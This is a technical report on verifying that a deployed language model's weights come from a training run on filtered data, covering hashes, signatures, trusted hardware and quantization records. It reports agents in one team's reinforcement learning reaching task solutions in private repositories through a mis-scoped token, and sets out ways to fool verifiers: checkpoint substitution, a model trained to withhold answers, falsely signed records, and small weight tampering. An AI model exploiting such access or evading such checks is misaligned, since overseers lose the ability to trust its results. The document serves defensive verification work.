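# Linking a deployed AI model's weights to a training run attested as filtered

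## What a claim of filtered training leaves unproved

A large language model is a program that continues a text, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little as the model practices predicting enormous amounts of text, and the content of that text shapes what the model can later do. Some developers therefore filter out documents on subjects like biological weapons before training. They may have reason to prove this to a verifier, such as a regulator, a customer or a foreign government.

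Even if a verifier accepts proof that the filter ran and that a training run used only the text that passed it, the proof covers only that run. It doesn't show that the deployed model came from that run without further training. The developer could have deployed a model from a different run, or trained the model further on unfiltered text, and the proof would be the same. Ruling this out requires linking the deployed weights to the filtered run and to all the training that followed it.

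### How a model comes about

Training proceeds in stages. Each stage is one continuous piece of training with its own data and settings, and it normally starts from the previous stage's final weights. During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models and gives an unusually full account of the process. Pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, used 21.92 trillion tokens for the team's 7-billion-parameter model (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights). Mid-training then used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text. Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model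 scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The team did this on separate copies of the model for different fields, then merged the copies. Supervised fine-tuning, or training on worked demonstrations, used another 250 billion tokens, and a brief last training stage taught the model to stop repeating itself. Finally, the team converted the weights into smaller formats for serving, including one that stores most numbers in about 4 bits instead of 16.

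Other developers vary the order and the amounts. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for mid-training and, for their 7-billion-parameter model, 50 billion more to help it handle long documents. They followed this with fine-tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

Distillation, or training one model on the output of another, can happen at different stages of training. In *K2-Horizon* it begins in pretraining. About 10 trillion tokens of the corpus are synthetic, and models such as Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B generated much of that text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 generated most of the fine-tuning demonstrations.

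Training is also less linear than a list of stages suggests. The pretraining run of the 7-billion-parameter K2 model jumped back to an earlier checkpoint 43 times, once by 22,124 steps, and mid-training began from the average of four late checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues ran fine-tuning and each stage after it several times with different settings. A developer thus ends up with many closely related sets of weights (the K2 Team published 380 checkpoints for its six models) and could choose the wrong one by accident.

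### What the filter is for

Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge tends to stay in the weights, and anyone who has them can recover it with a little more training. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning it at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models, using 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for mid-training. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general tests, scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and resisted deliberate retraining far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards.

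The unfiltered model in that comparison had the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens. The two models' weight files have the same size and format, and general tests barely distinguish the models. A developer who had both could therefore carry out checkpoint substitution, which means presenting evidence about one set of weights while releasing or serving another. Questions about dangerous biology would expose the swap, unless the developer had also trained the unfiltered model to withhold correct answers.

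### The claim in full

What a verifier wants to hear from the developer has three parts:

1. Origin: the weights in use came out of this training run.
2. Filtering: the data of this run passed this filter policy, meaning a rule, fixed in advance, for which documents to remove.
3. Completeness: no other data and no other model contributed to the weights.

Taken literally, the completeness claim is false for any model with a history like that of *K2-Horizon*, to which at least four other models contributed text. Developers could instead claim that nothing outside a declared list contributed. The verifier then has to ask what the developer of each listed model trained it on. The completeness claim covers the weights' full lineage, which is all the stages, data and other models behind them.

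*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formally defines a "proof of training data". Suppose a developer trains on data *D\** and obtains weights *W\**. In a valid proof, the verifier accepts the honest account with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and rejects any feasible false account, one that names different data for the same *W\**, with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half. The honest developer needs this allowance for error because small hardware irregularities keep two runs of the same training from producing exactly the same weights. A verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

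The definition describes one run on one dataset. A released model has several runs behind it, and the verifier needs an answer for each.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short string computed from a file of any size. SHA-256, for example, produces a string of 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash. Two files with matching hashes can therefore be treated as identical for practical purposes. A mismatch shows only that the files differ somewhere, and the difference may have no effect on the model.

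A commitment is a published value, often a hash, that fixes data or weights without revealing them. The developer can publish it now and later show the data to an auditor, who recomputes the value to check whether the data has changed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system named ZkAudit in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then supplies a mathematical proof that training on the dataset produced the weights.

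A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed exactly these words, but the check doesn't show whether the words are true.

An attestation is a signed statement that a particular computation took place on particular inputs. A company or a chip can sign one. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine and can sign a report of the code it loaded. The signing key is in the hardware, so a verifier who trusts the chip's manufacturer can rely less on the developer. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking AI training, treats such hardware as an incomplete safeguard because attacks through the host machine or the chip's inner workings remain possible. Mathematical proofs avoid that weakness, but they still require a great deal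 of computation for large models.

### How far an attestation of the filtered run reaches

A flawless attestation would establish the filtering claim for one training run by showing that trusted hardware ran the committed filter over the committed collection of text, and that the training program read only the filter's output. If the attestation also contains the hash of the run's last checkpoint, it covers that one file and no other.

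The deployed weights are almost never the file that the attested run produced. Mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all change the weights, and conversion rewrites them in another format, so the claim that they came from that run needs further evidence for each step. Attestations also can't prove completeness, because each is evidence that a computation took place, and no number of them can rule out other computations elsewhere.

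Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that developers rarely bind claims about training to the files the claims describe. They propose signing each claim together with the file's hash, so that it applies only to those exact bytes. This works well against an outsider who swaps files on a download site, but much less well against the developer, who holds the signing key and can sign a false claim about the right file.

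### An invented model

Take Larch, an invented model with 7 billion parameters. Its developer has a perfect attestation for pretraining and nothing else.

| Stage | What the developer does | Where the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trains on 500 billion tokens of filtered text | The attestation covers one run; the next stage starts from a checkpoint of another |
| Mid-training | Trains on 50 billion tokens of selected text | The selected text skipped the filter or met a laxer one |
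| Fine-tuning | Trains on example conversations | A model that learned from unfiltered text wrote the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Lets Larch attempt tasks while another model scores the attempts | The text arises during training, too late for a filter that ran beforehand, and the scoring model brings in a lineage of its own |
| Conversion | Turns 16-bit weights into a 4-bit version | The new file's hash matches no earlier record |
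| Release or serving | Publishes the file, or answers requests with it | The file, or the model behind the service, is not Larch |

The attestation covers 500 billion of the 550 billion tokens used in pretraining and mid-training, or about 91%. This percentage is a poor measure of assurance because developers choose mid-training text for its effect on particular abilities, which can include competence in a dangerous subject.

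The breaks also differ in whether they make the claim false. Mid-training on unfiltered text does, because it exposes the model to material the claim says was excluded. Converting a 16-bit file of about 14 gigabytes to a 4-bit file of roughly 3.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead, may involve nothing but rounding the numbers, so the claim may well still be true. The evidence doesn't cover the converted file, though, because a verifier who sees only that the two hashes differ cannot tell an honest conversion from a substitution.

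### Who might be making the claim

How much evidence is enough depends on the developer. A careless developer believes its own claim but is wrong. The K2 Team reports a mistake of this kind from its reinforcement learning. The team placed an access token in its AI agents' working environments so that they could make more requests to GitHub, a site that hosts code. The token also mistakenly gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks. No declared list of training material would have included those solutions. Secure chips and secret keys do little about such mistakes. An automatic log of what the training program and its agents fetch does far more, because a form that staff fill in from memory would repeat the error.

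Choi and colleagues design their checks for a "covert adversary", a developer who cheats only when discovery is unlikely. If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain from cheating, a 10% chance of discovery is enough to wipe out the expected profit. Rerunning small random samples of the training can achieve this chance when the lie concerns much of the run. However, Choi and colleagues accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a false account that differs from the truth in only a few data points. This limits what the checks can show about filtering. A filter like the strict one in *Deep Ignorance* removes about 8% of documents, so if a developer trained on the whole unfiltered collection, a sample would have a fair chance of including some of them. If the developer added back only a few hundred laboratory manuals, a sample would be very unlikely to detect the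 change.

A state with large resources can attack the verifier's tools. It may own the chips and have the laboratories to open them, it can compel the people who sign, and it can run an undeclared second data center. Choi and colleagues also consider this case, since countries that build militarily important AI may not believe one another's statements about it. Hashes should remain secure even against a state, but other assumptions look weaker. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that keeps a signed record of every update to the weights, tested on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Its practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can neither forge the program's behavior nor extract or alter its code. That assumption seems fair for a research group publishing a paper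 but is hard to believe for an intelligence service.

### Released weights and served weights

When a developer releases weights, anyone can download the file, hash it and compare the result with a signed record. A match confirms that the file is the one in the record, but it doesn't show what the model was trained on. Many commercial models are available only through a programming interface (API), so users receive text but nobody outside the developer sees the weights that produced it.

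Liu and Sharma explain that what their method can verify depends on what the developer opens. If the training data and procedure are open, a verifier can check both what the model was trained on and what was left out. If only the weights are open, the verifier can still check that particular texts, such as the questions of a test, were absent from training. For a filtering claim, that would help only with hazardous documents the verifier can name and produce. With API access alone, the method can't certify what was in the training data or what was absent from it.

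The developer of a served model could publish the hash of the 4-bit Larch but load different weights. It could serve those weights to all users or only a few, and switch back whenever an auditor is due.

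## When two sets of weights count as the same model

Developers often convert, split, round or extend a model's weights before anyone uses them. Whether the result is still the same model depends on what "same" means, and a claim of filtered training relies on three meanings.

### Bytes, function and descent

- Identical bytes: every bit of the two files agrees. Matching hashes establish this, and whatever someone has proved about one file then holds for the other.
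- Same function up to rounding: run with suitable code, the two files give the same output for every input, apart from differences that come from rounding the numbers. Nobody can try every input, so the verifier has to look at the conversion instead. Each number in the new file must be a number from the old one, possibly moved or rounded.
- Common descent: both sets of weights go back to the same training run, however much later training has changed either of them.

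Two sets of weights with identical bytes also, for practical purposes, compute the same function and descend from the same training run. But weights can share a function or a training run without sharing the other. Suppose the developer of Larch, the invented 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tunes it on unfiltered virology papers. The result descends from the attested run but computes a different function from Larch. The developer could also train an unfiltered model to imitate Larch's answers. The two models might then agree on every question a verifier asks, despite having no training run in common.

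Matching answers would be weak evidence that two models are the same, because both can lack the same knowledge today and still differ greatly in how long retraining would take to teach it to them.

A filtering claim requires identical bytes wherever weights pass from one step to the next. The last checkpoint of the attested run must be the exact file that mid-training loads, and the last file on record must be the exact file that users download or the servers load (proving which weights answer a request takes further methods). A conversion changes the bytes, so the weights before and after it must instead compute the same function up to rounding, which rules out hidden training in between. Training changes the function as well, so the weights after a training stage must descend from the earlier ones, and there must be a full account of what else went into them. Descent alone isn't enough,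 because the virology version of Larch also has the right descent. Statistical tests can sometimes detect common descent without the developer's help, but they don't show what else went in.

### Hashing a file of many gigabytes

Ordinary SHA-256 works through a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the one before. It is faster to cut a large file into blocks, hash the blocks in parallel, and then hash the list of hashes. A common version is the Merkle tree, in which a program hashes neighboring pairs of hashes together, then pairs of the results, until one root hash remains.

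*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses blocks of 8,192 bytes by default. At that size, Larch's 14-gigabyte file would give about 1.7 million blocks and need 21 rounds of pairing. Changing one weight changes the hash of its block and the hashes on the path up to the root, but no others. A model too large for the memory of a GPU (the type of processor that runs most large models) can be hashed in chunks. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes loading and hashing one chunk, freeing the memory before loading the next, and then building the tree from the stored hashes.

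The root hash depends on the size and order of the blocks, and it differs from the SHA-256 value that a standard tool gives for the whole file. A training record has to name the hashing method, because a verifier who uses a different one will get a different value for the same file and may suspect fraud.

Gan and Ghodsi's software can also produce a hash for each layer of the model. If a developer says that fine-tuning changed only some layers, the verifier can check that the hashes of the other layers are unchanged.

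Hashing can be much faster on a GPU than on a CPU. Gan and Ghodsi computed SHA-256 tree hashes on a workstation GPU 1.1 to 30 times as fast as a conventional signing tool hashed the same models on a CPU, and up to 52 times as fast on an A100, a data-center GPU. For tree hashes built with SHA-3, another hash function, the workstation GPU was up to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The speedup is smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Four different GPU types gave identical hashes, which matters more for verification than speed. The largest model tested had 1.6 billion parameters, and the CPU tool hashed its input sequentially, so a well-parallelized CPU program might narrow the gap.

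Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a model while it downloads adds under 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards adds up to 53%. Hashing during the download therefore adds too little time to justify leaving a checkpoint unhashed.

### What a signature adds

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show who vouches for it. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, defines a standard way to show this with a signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signer makes a manifest that lists every file in the release with its hash, then signs the manifest. The list can include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, as well as the weights. The signature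 is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this format and gives the main example of its use, NVIDIA, which has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, among the adopters. Version 1.1.1 of the signing software, *model-signing*, works with ordinary keys, certificates and keys held in separate security devices. Checking signatures has spread more slowly than signing. Kliukovkin reports that operators who serve models still have to verify signatures by hand, and has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used serving platform.

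CoSAI separates three claims that someone might sign: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. The 2025 version of OMS covers the first. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add information such as the sources of training data, which would bring it closer to supporting a filtering claim. Even then, the signature would only make the signer accountable for the claim. In CoSAI's scheme, a user who discovers a false claim trusts that signer less in future, which is a weak remedy against a developer with one very valuable model to release.

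CoSAI also advises developers to sign the model both at the end of training and at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. The earlier signature is more useful for a filtering claim because it identifies the exact file that every later conversion must start from.

### Changes that involve no training

CoSAI calls for a new signature after any technique that alters a model, including several techniques that involve no training. A verifier can link the new file to the old one by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, or by relying on a record of the conversion.

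| Change | What happens to the numbers | Can a verifier repeat it exactly? | What the record should name |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-format conversion | They move to a new layout, sometimes with light rounding | Usually, with the same converter | Input and output hashes, converter and version |
| Splitting across machines | They stay the same but sit in several files | Yes, or the verifier can rejoin the pieces | How the pieces fit together |
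| Lower precision | Each is rounded to one of a few values | Only with the exact settings | Hashes, rounding recipe, calibration file, software build |
| Pruning | Some are deleted or set to zero | Yes, if the rule is fixed and its data available | The rule and any data behind it |
| Merging an adapter | A small trained update is added | Yes, with the same arithmetic | Hashes of both inputs, scaling, and the adapter's own training record |

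Conversion to lower precision, or quantization, causes the most trouble. GGUF is a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. A typical 4-bit GGUF file divides the weights into blocks and stores a short code for each weight and a scale for each block, so that a weight is roughly the scale times the code. The conversion program searches for the scale with the smallest error. It may also use an importance matrix, which holds statistics from running the model on sample text, to decide which errors matter most. A tiny difference in arithmetic can lead the program to choose a different scale, which changes the stored bytes.

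*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, 198 of which contained weight files. None of the 198 recorded the full build environment (the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion), and the GGUF format has no field for it. By the strict standard that requires this full record, an outsider could not rebuild any of the files from the published information.

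Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories. They could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone. It omitted whether the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice, and, for some models, which precision each part of the model gets. With both settings supplied, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on x86 processors, and five of eight on ARM processors. For one repository, Liu and Tsai also rebuilt the 16-bit GGUF file exactly from the original developer's checkpoint. Recomputing an importance matrix did not give a match, so the publisher has to supply that file and its hash.

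A developer defending a filtering claim can avoid most of these obstacles by disclosing its settings. One compiler setting made the output identical on every platform that Liu and Tsai tested, while raising perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 0.06%. A verifier can reasonably ask for an exact rebuild, but this requires the full-precision weights. A developer that keeps those weights secret would have to make them available under supervision.

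Without an exact rebuild, the verifier can only check that the new numbers are close to the old ones. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from the differences between honest builds, and more could go undetected if the verifier has to allow for a wider range of builds. In Larch, 0.2% would be 14 million weights. Their test did not detect a targeted edit to the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. A signature on the 4-bit file doesn't solve this problem, because a cheat can also sign a file they have tampered with.

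Converting a model to lower precision can change how it behaves, even when the verifier can repeat the conversion exactly. The importance matrix also brings text into a step that involves no training. In honest use, that text affects only how the program rounds the weights, but a developer who claims that no undeclared data contributed to the model should still declare it.

Pruning can change a model more than rounding does. Removing a whole layer, for instance, changes the function the model computes, so the verifier has to rely on the pruned weights' descent from the original ones and on repeating the removal. A simple rule such as "delete the weights closest to zero" leaves little room for abuse. If the developer tried many deletions and kept the one that scored best on some dataset, that selection was a form of training, and the dataset belongs in the record.

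An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the base model's weights fixed. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, give the formula for LoRA, a common type:

ΔW = (α/r) · B · A

Here B and A are two thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α sets the strength of the update. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. To merge the adapter, the developer adds ΔW to the base weights and saves the sum. A verifier who has the base weights and ΔW can repeat the addition, but can't tell from it what data the adapter was trained on. If the adapter was trained on unfiltered text, the merged model includes the effects of that training, and the filtering claim is false.

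### A conversion record in practice

Some developers already keep conversion records for their own use. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI Training Platform Team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how the team trained DeepSeek-V4 models further for operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The team kept records of continued pretraining (a kind of mid-training), fine-tuning, conversion, deployment and evaluation.

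When the converter turns a fine-tuned checkpoint into files for serving, it writes a manifest into the same directory as the new weights. The manifest records the converted model's identifier, the training run, the checkpoint's directory and iteration number, the output directory, and the earlier continued-pretraining run. The launch procedure reads this manifest and writes a second one that links the weights to a service address. The team relies on the manifest, rather than the name a model is served under, to identify the model, so several versions can run under one name without confusion.

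Each link in these records also has a confidence level. The highest level means that one stage directly read the manifest of the previous stage. The link from continued pretraining to fine-tuning has a lower level because the software only checks that fine-tuning loaded its checkpoint from the path where continued pretraining had saved one.

The manifests in *SLAI T-Rex* would help a careless developer find out which checkpoint it had deployed, but they would do much less for an outside verifier. They identify weights by path, and the paper mentions neither hashes nor signatures. If someone overwrites a checkpoint between two stages, the paths still match. Anyone with write access to the directory could also edit or fabricate a manifest, and a late entry would not look suspicious because the system lets staff register old experiments.

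Hashes of the input and output files would identify the exact files each manifest describes, and a signature with a trusted timestamp would establish its author and date. The verifier would still have to repeat the conversion, or trust whoever ran it, to know that the output came from the input.

### Hard cases

A developer can leave an adapter unmerged and load it only at serving time. The base file then matches its signed hash, but users get the behavior of the base and adapter combined. The claim therefore has to cover everything that takes part in producing the answer. Li and colleagues' service requires the base model, adapter, tokenizer and generation settings to match an approved definition. They also test that the adapter contributes to the output, because someone could load the right file with its scaling set to zero.

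Averaging two models' weights produces a file that matches neither parent and computes a different function from both, although a verifier who has both parents can repeat the arithmetic. The average descends from both, so the filtering claim must hold for each. The K2 Team averaged four checkpoints from a single run, so if that run had been filtered, the claim would have held for all four. An average of a filtered and an unfiltered model fails the test, even if the unfiltered model contributes only a small share.

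Changing the tokenizer can change the model's function even if the weights stay identical, because the same sentence now reaches the model as different tokens. The model may work badly, but the filtering claim remains true because no new text has influenced the weights. If the developer adds new tokens and trains the model to use them, that is another training stage and needs its own record. Even when the filtering claim holds, the files released with the weights should be protected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates, the fixed text placed around a user's message, and through metadata files, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs blocks that attack.

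A search tool can supply the documents that the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use hazardous information when it appears in their input, so the product may give dangerous answers even though the weights are the same in all three senses and the claim about their training is still true. A verifier who cares about the product has to ask for a separate commitment about its tools. The verifier should also ask whether the model had the search tool during reinforcement learning, because text retrieved then could have influenced the weights.

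## Signed records, trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs for a single stage

To link the weights a stage produces to the weights and data it started with, a verifier can rely on a signed account of the stage, on hardware that measured the stage as it ran, or on a mathematical proof that the new weights follow from the old ones and the data. (Replay, which means repeating part of the training to see whether it gives the recorded result, is another option, with its own problems.) These approaches differ in whom the verifier has to trust, and even more in whether they can rule out undeclared data, which is data the stage trained on but its training record omits.

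### What goes into a training record

A training record is a signed account of one stage. Tan and colleagues list six things it should contain:

| Entry | Contents | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Names, versions and hashes of datasets, and the rules for sampling from them | Comparing the data with the filter's output |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and their exact versions | Seeing which files the program reads |
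| Software | Hash of the system image, versions of important libraries | Setting up the same environment again |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds and the like, in hashed form | Checking settings that the developer reveals later |
| Hardware | Type of processor and driver versions, in hashed form | Explaining small numerical differences in a repeat |
| Run | Start and end times, a checksum of the logs, hashes of the output files | Identifying the weights the run produced |

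The list has no entry for the run's starting weights or the filter policy, and a filtering claim needs both. Without the hash of the starting weights, a record of Larch's mid-training would fit a run that continued either the filtered model or an unfiltered one.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype that does record the starting model. An engineer uploads the model, dataset and settings to a training platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, and computes SHA-256 hashes of the files. It then writes and signs two documents. The first, a link file, lists the hashes of the training step's input and output files in the format of in-toto, a framework for documenting the steps of a software supply chain. The second, a bill of materials in the standard CycloneDX format, describes the model,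 data and environment and refers to the link file. A verifier can check the signatures, or upload a dataset or model to see whether its hash appears in the link file.

These records take very little time to produce. On a computer with one consumer GPU, training took between 13 seconds (for 5 passes over the data) and 231 seconds (for 100 passes), while generating the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds every time. For a large model, hashing the data would probably take most of the time needed to produce the records. Larch's 500 billion tokens would come to roughly 2 terabytes of text, which a processor core hashing a gigabyte per second would finish in a little over half an hour.

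To check the records, Tan and colleagues propose an "attestation-aware promotion gate", a program that examines a model or dataset before it may enter training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate verifies signatures, scans the files for malicious code, allows, quarantines or blocks them, and logs each decision. For example, if a team downloads a checkpoint that lacks a signer's identity and is in a format that can run code when it loads, the gate quarantines it until someone repackages it or supplies the missing evidence.

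The gate also checks a list of claims about the release. Apart from the model's name and hash, these mostly concern the security of the user's computers: the file format, any code that comes with the weights, scan results, basic tests, and the permissions the model needs. For a filtering claim, the gate would be most useful between stages. It could block mid-training from starting with a checkpoint whose hash is missing from the pretraining record, which would stop a developer from using the wrong one of several hundred by mistake. The gate would be less useful to an outside verifier, since the developer runs it and writes its rules. Tan and colleagues outline an evaluation of the gate but report no measurements.

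### A valid signature on a false record

Suppose Larch's developer trains on the filtered collection plus a folder of virology papers, then signs a record that lists only the filtered collection. The signature is valid, and the filtered collection and released weights both match their hashes in the record. Every check passes because the hashes only identify the files and the signature only identifies who signed the record. None of the checks establishes that training on this data produced these weights, so the verifier has to take the developer's word for it.

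Vandendriessche and colleagues deal with this by having a neutral platform run the training instead of the developer. Users can upload files and choose settings but can't run their own code, so they have no ordinary way to secretly add data or edit the record. The verifier has to trust the platform's operator instead, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service. The verifier also has to trust that nobody has stolen the single key that signs all the records or broken out of the container.

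This approach limits flexibility because the platform supports only approved TensorFlow jobs that classify or predict from tables and images. A company that trains large language models writes much of its own training code and would have to hand that code, along with its data, to the operator for approval and execution. Few companies are likely to agree to that unless a law requires it.

Even an honest platform checks only that a dataset has the right structure, not whether its contents are acceptable, so an unfiltered collection in the right format gets an equally valid record. That record would contain the unfiltered collection's hash, and the verifier would notice that the data was unfiltered only by comparing that hash with the hash of the filter's output.

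### Following a run from machine start to signed hash

Hardware can take over part of the operator's role. AICert, a tool from the company Mithril Security, uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements of a computer's software and signs them. The measurements go into registers that software can add to but can't set freely. Each addition replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement:

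new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Because every value depends on all the earlier ones, software that loads later can't erase the trace of what loaded before it. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes a run as follows:

1. The machine starts from a fixed, public system image. As each layer of software loads, beginning with the firmware, the TPM stores its measurement.
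2. The AICert server downloads the starting model and the other files that the configuration names, hashes them, and stores the hashes in register 14.
3. The training program runs.
4. The server hashes the output files and stores the hashes in register 8.
5. The server requests a "quote", a list of the register values signed with a key that derives from the hardware. The cloud provider vouches for the key.
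6. A user's software compares the boot measurements in the quote with the known values for the public image.

The last step covers only the software. AICert can't determine in advance which dataset a developer should have used, so users have to compare the input and output hashes themselves. A verifier who skips this learns only that an approved program trained some model on some data. The documentation also has users compare some input files by SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A developer who prepares such a pair could show one file to the verifier and train on the other, so a filtering claim should use SHA-256 throughout.

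A TPM records which software a machine loaded, but it doesn't protect the memory while that software runs. The verifier therefore has to trust the cloud provider not to interfere, as well as the TPM's maker and whoever reviewed the system image. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* (August 2025) also describes AICert as still in development and unfit for production.

### Why the protected area has to hash the output

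A trusted execution environment (TEE) shields a program's memory. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) ran whole training jobs inside one using Intel's SGX, which sets up a protected area called an enclave within an ordinary program's memory. A developer who owns the machine and controls its operating system still can't change what happens in the enclave.

The developer can tamper with files whenever they are outside the enclave. If the enclave hashed a dataset on disk and then read it again for training, the developer could swap the file between the two reads. Duddu and colleagues avoid this by hashing each input as it enters the enclave's memory, so the program trains on exactly the bytes it hashed. Similarly, if the enclave wrote the trained weights to disk and an ordinary program hashed them there, the developer could replace them before they were hashed, and the signed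 report would contain the hash of weights that the run never produced. The enclave has to hash the weights itself while they are still in protected memory, and put the hash in the report before the chip signs it.

For a training run, the signature covers

h(M), h(A), h(D)

where M is the trained model, A the file that describes its architecture, D the training data, and h the hash. This supplies the connection that the developer's own signature could not, because the approved code signs only after it has computed M from D.

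The hash of D can also connect the weights to the filter. Duddu and colleagues call their general method property attestation. The enclave measures a property of a dataset or model and signs the result together with the hash. They demonstrated it on the proportions of different groups in census records and photographs of faces, but it would work for any property that a Python program can measure. A program could apply the filter policy to every document in D, and the enclave could sign a statement that none failed. If the same h(D) appears in this statement and in the training report, the run that produced M used data that passes the filter.

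The largest model in these tests, an image classifier, had 14.7 million parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as Larch. Training it took almost 11 hours on an ordinary processor without a GPU. Hashing and signing added 1.4 seconds, and the highest overhead for any of the six models was 0.32%. That percentage excludes the overhead of the enclave itself, because Duddu and colleagues compared their method with training that already ran in one.

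### What the report shows about the data

A signed hash of a dataset shows that the program read the dataset. To conclude that the program read nothing else, the verifier has to examine the code and the restrictions on it.

The software that Duddu and colleagues use to run Python in the enclave blocks every file that isn't on a list. It checks the hash of each file the list marks as "trusted", but lets the program read files marked as "allowed" without a check. Undeclared data could therefore enter through an allowed file if the training program doesn't hash the file itself. The list is part of what the chip measures, so a verifier can look for such files if the developer reveals the list.

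Data could also enter a stage over the network. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a certification service that runs jobs on a protected virtual machine with an H100, a data-center GPU from NVIDIA. The job has no network connection and can only read from one input directory and write to one output directory. The service hashes the inputs, the job's code and the outputs, and a separate enclave signs the results. The enclave's public key is part of its own hardware report, so anyone can check the certificate long after the machine has shut down. This matters for a filtering claim because a verifier may examine a stage months after it ended.

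Before the job starts, the service builds the job's software environment from instructions in the code archive and can download software packages while doing so. The certificate contains a hash of the instructions but not of everything downloaded, so an instruction to download a file from the developer's own server could bring in text that appears in no list of inputs. To prevent this, a verifier would have to read the instructions and insist on a fixed hash for each download.

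Akkus and Rimac assume that the job's code is public. Developers of large models may refuse to publish theirs, and would then need a reviewer whom both sides trust to read the code and confirm its hash. The reviewer would also have to look for text hidden in the code. Akkus and Rimac report 12 jobs that computed statistics on datasets, tested models or built software, but none that trained a model.

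If the code can read only inputs that it hashes, a hardware report can rule out undeclared data within the run. Training elsewhere can then affect the output only through the recorded inputs. But those inputs include the starting weights, and a hash of the weights doesn't show what data they were previously trained on.

### From eight GPUs to thousands

Confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside TEEs, now covers machines with several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs, with protection covering the main processor, the GPUs and the connections between them. Protection added 10 to 13% overhead when training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters. The arithmetic on the GPUs ran at full speed, and all the overhead came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange.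 Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, measured speed. They assumed that the protection was secure and did not test attestation.

Even with a slowdown of 10 to 13%, one such server could plausibly pretrain Larch. Pretraining would take about 2 × 10²² operations, by the common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Eight B200s at 40% of their peak speed would finish in about five weeks, and the protection would add about four days. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were nearly the same size and were trained on similar amounts of text, so hardware-attested training at that scale looks feasible.

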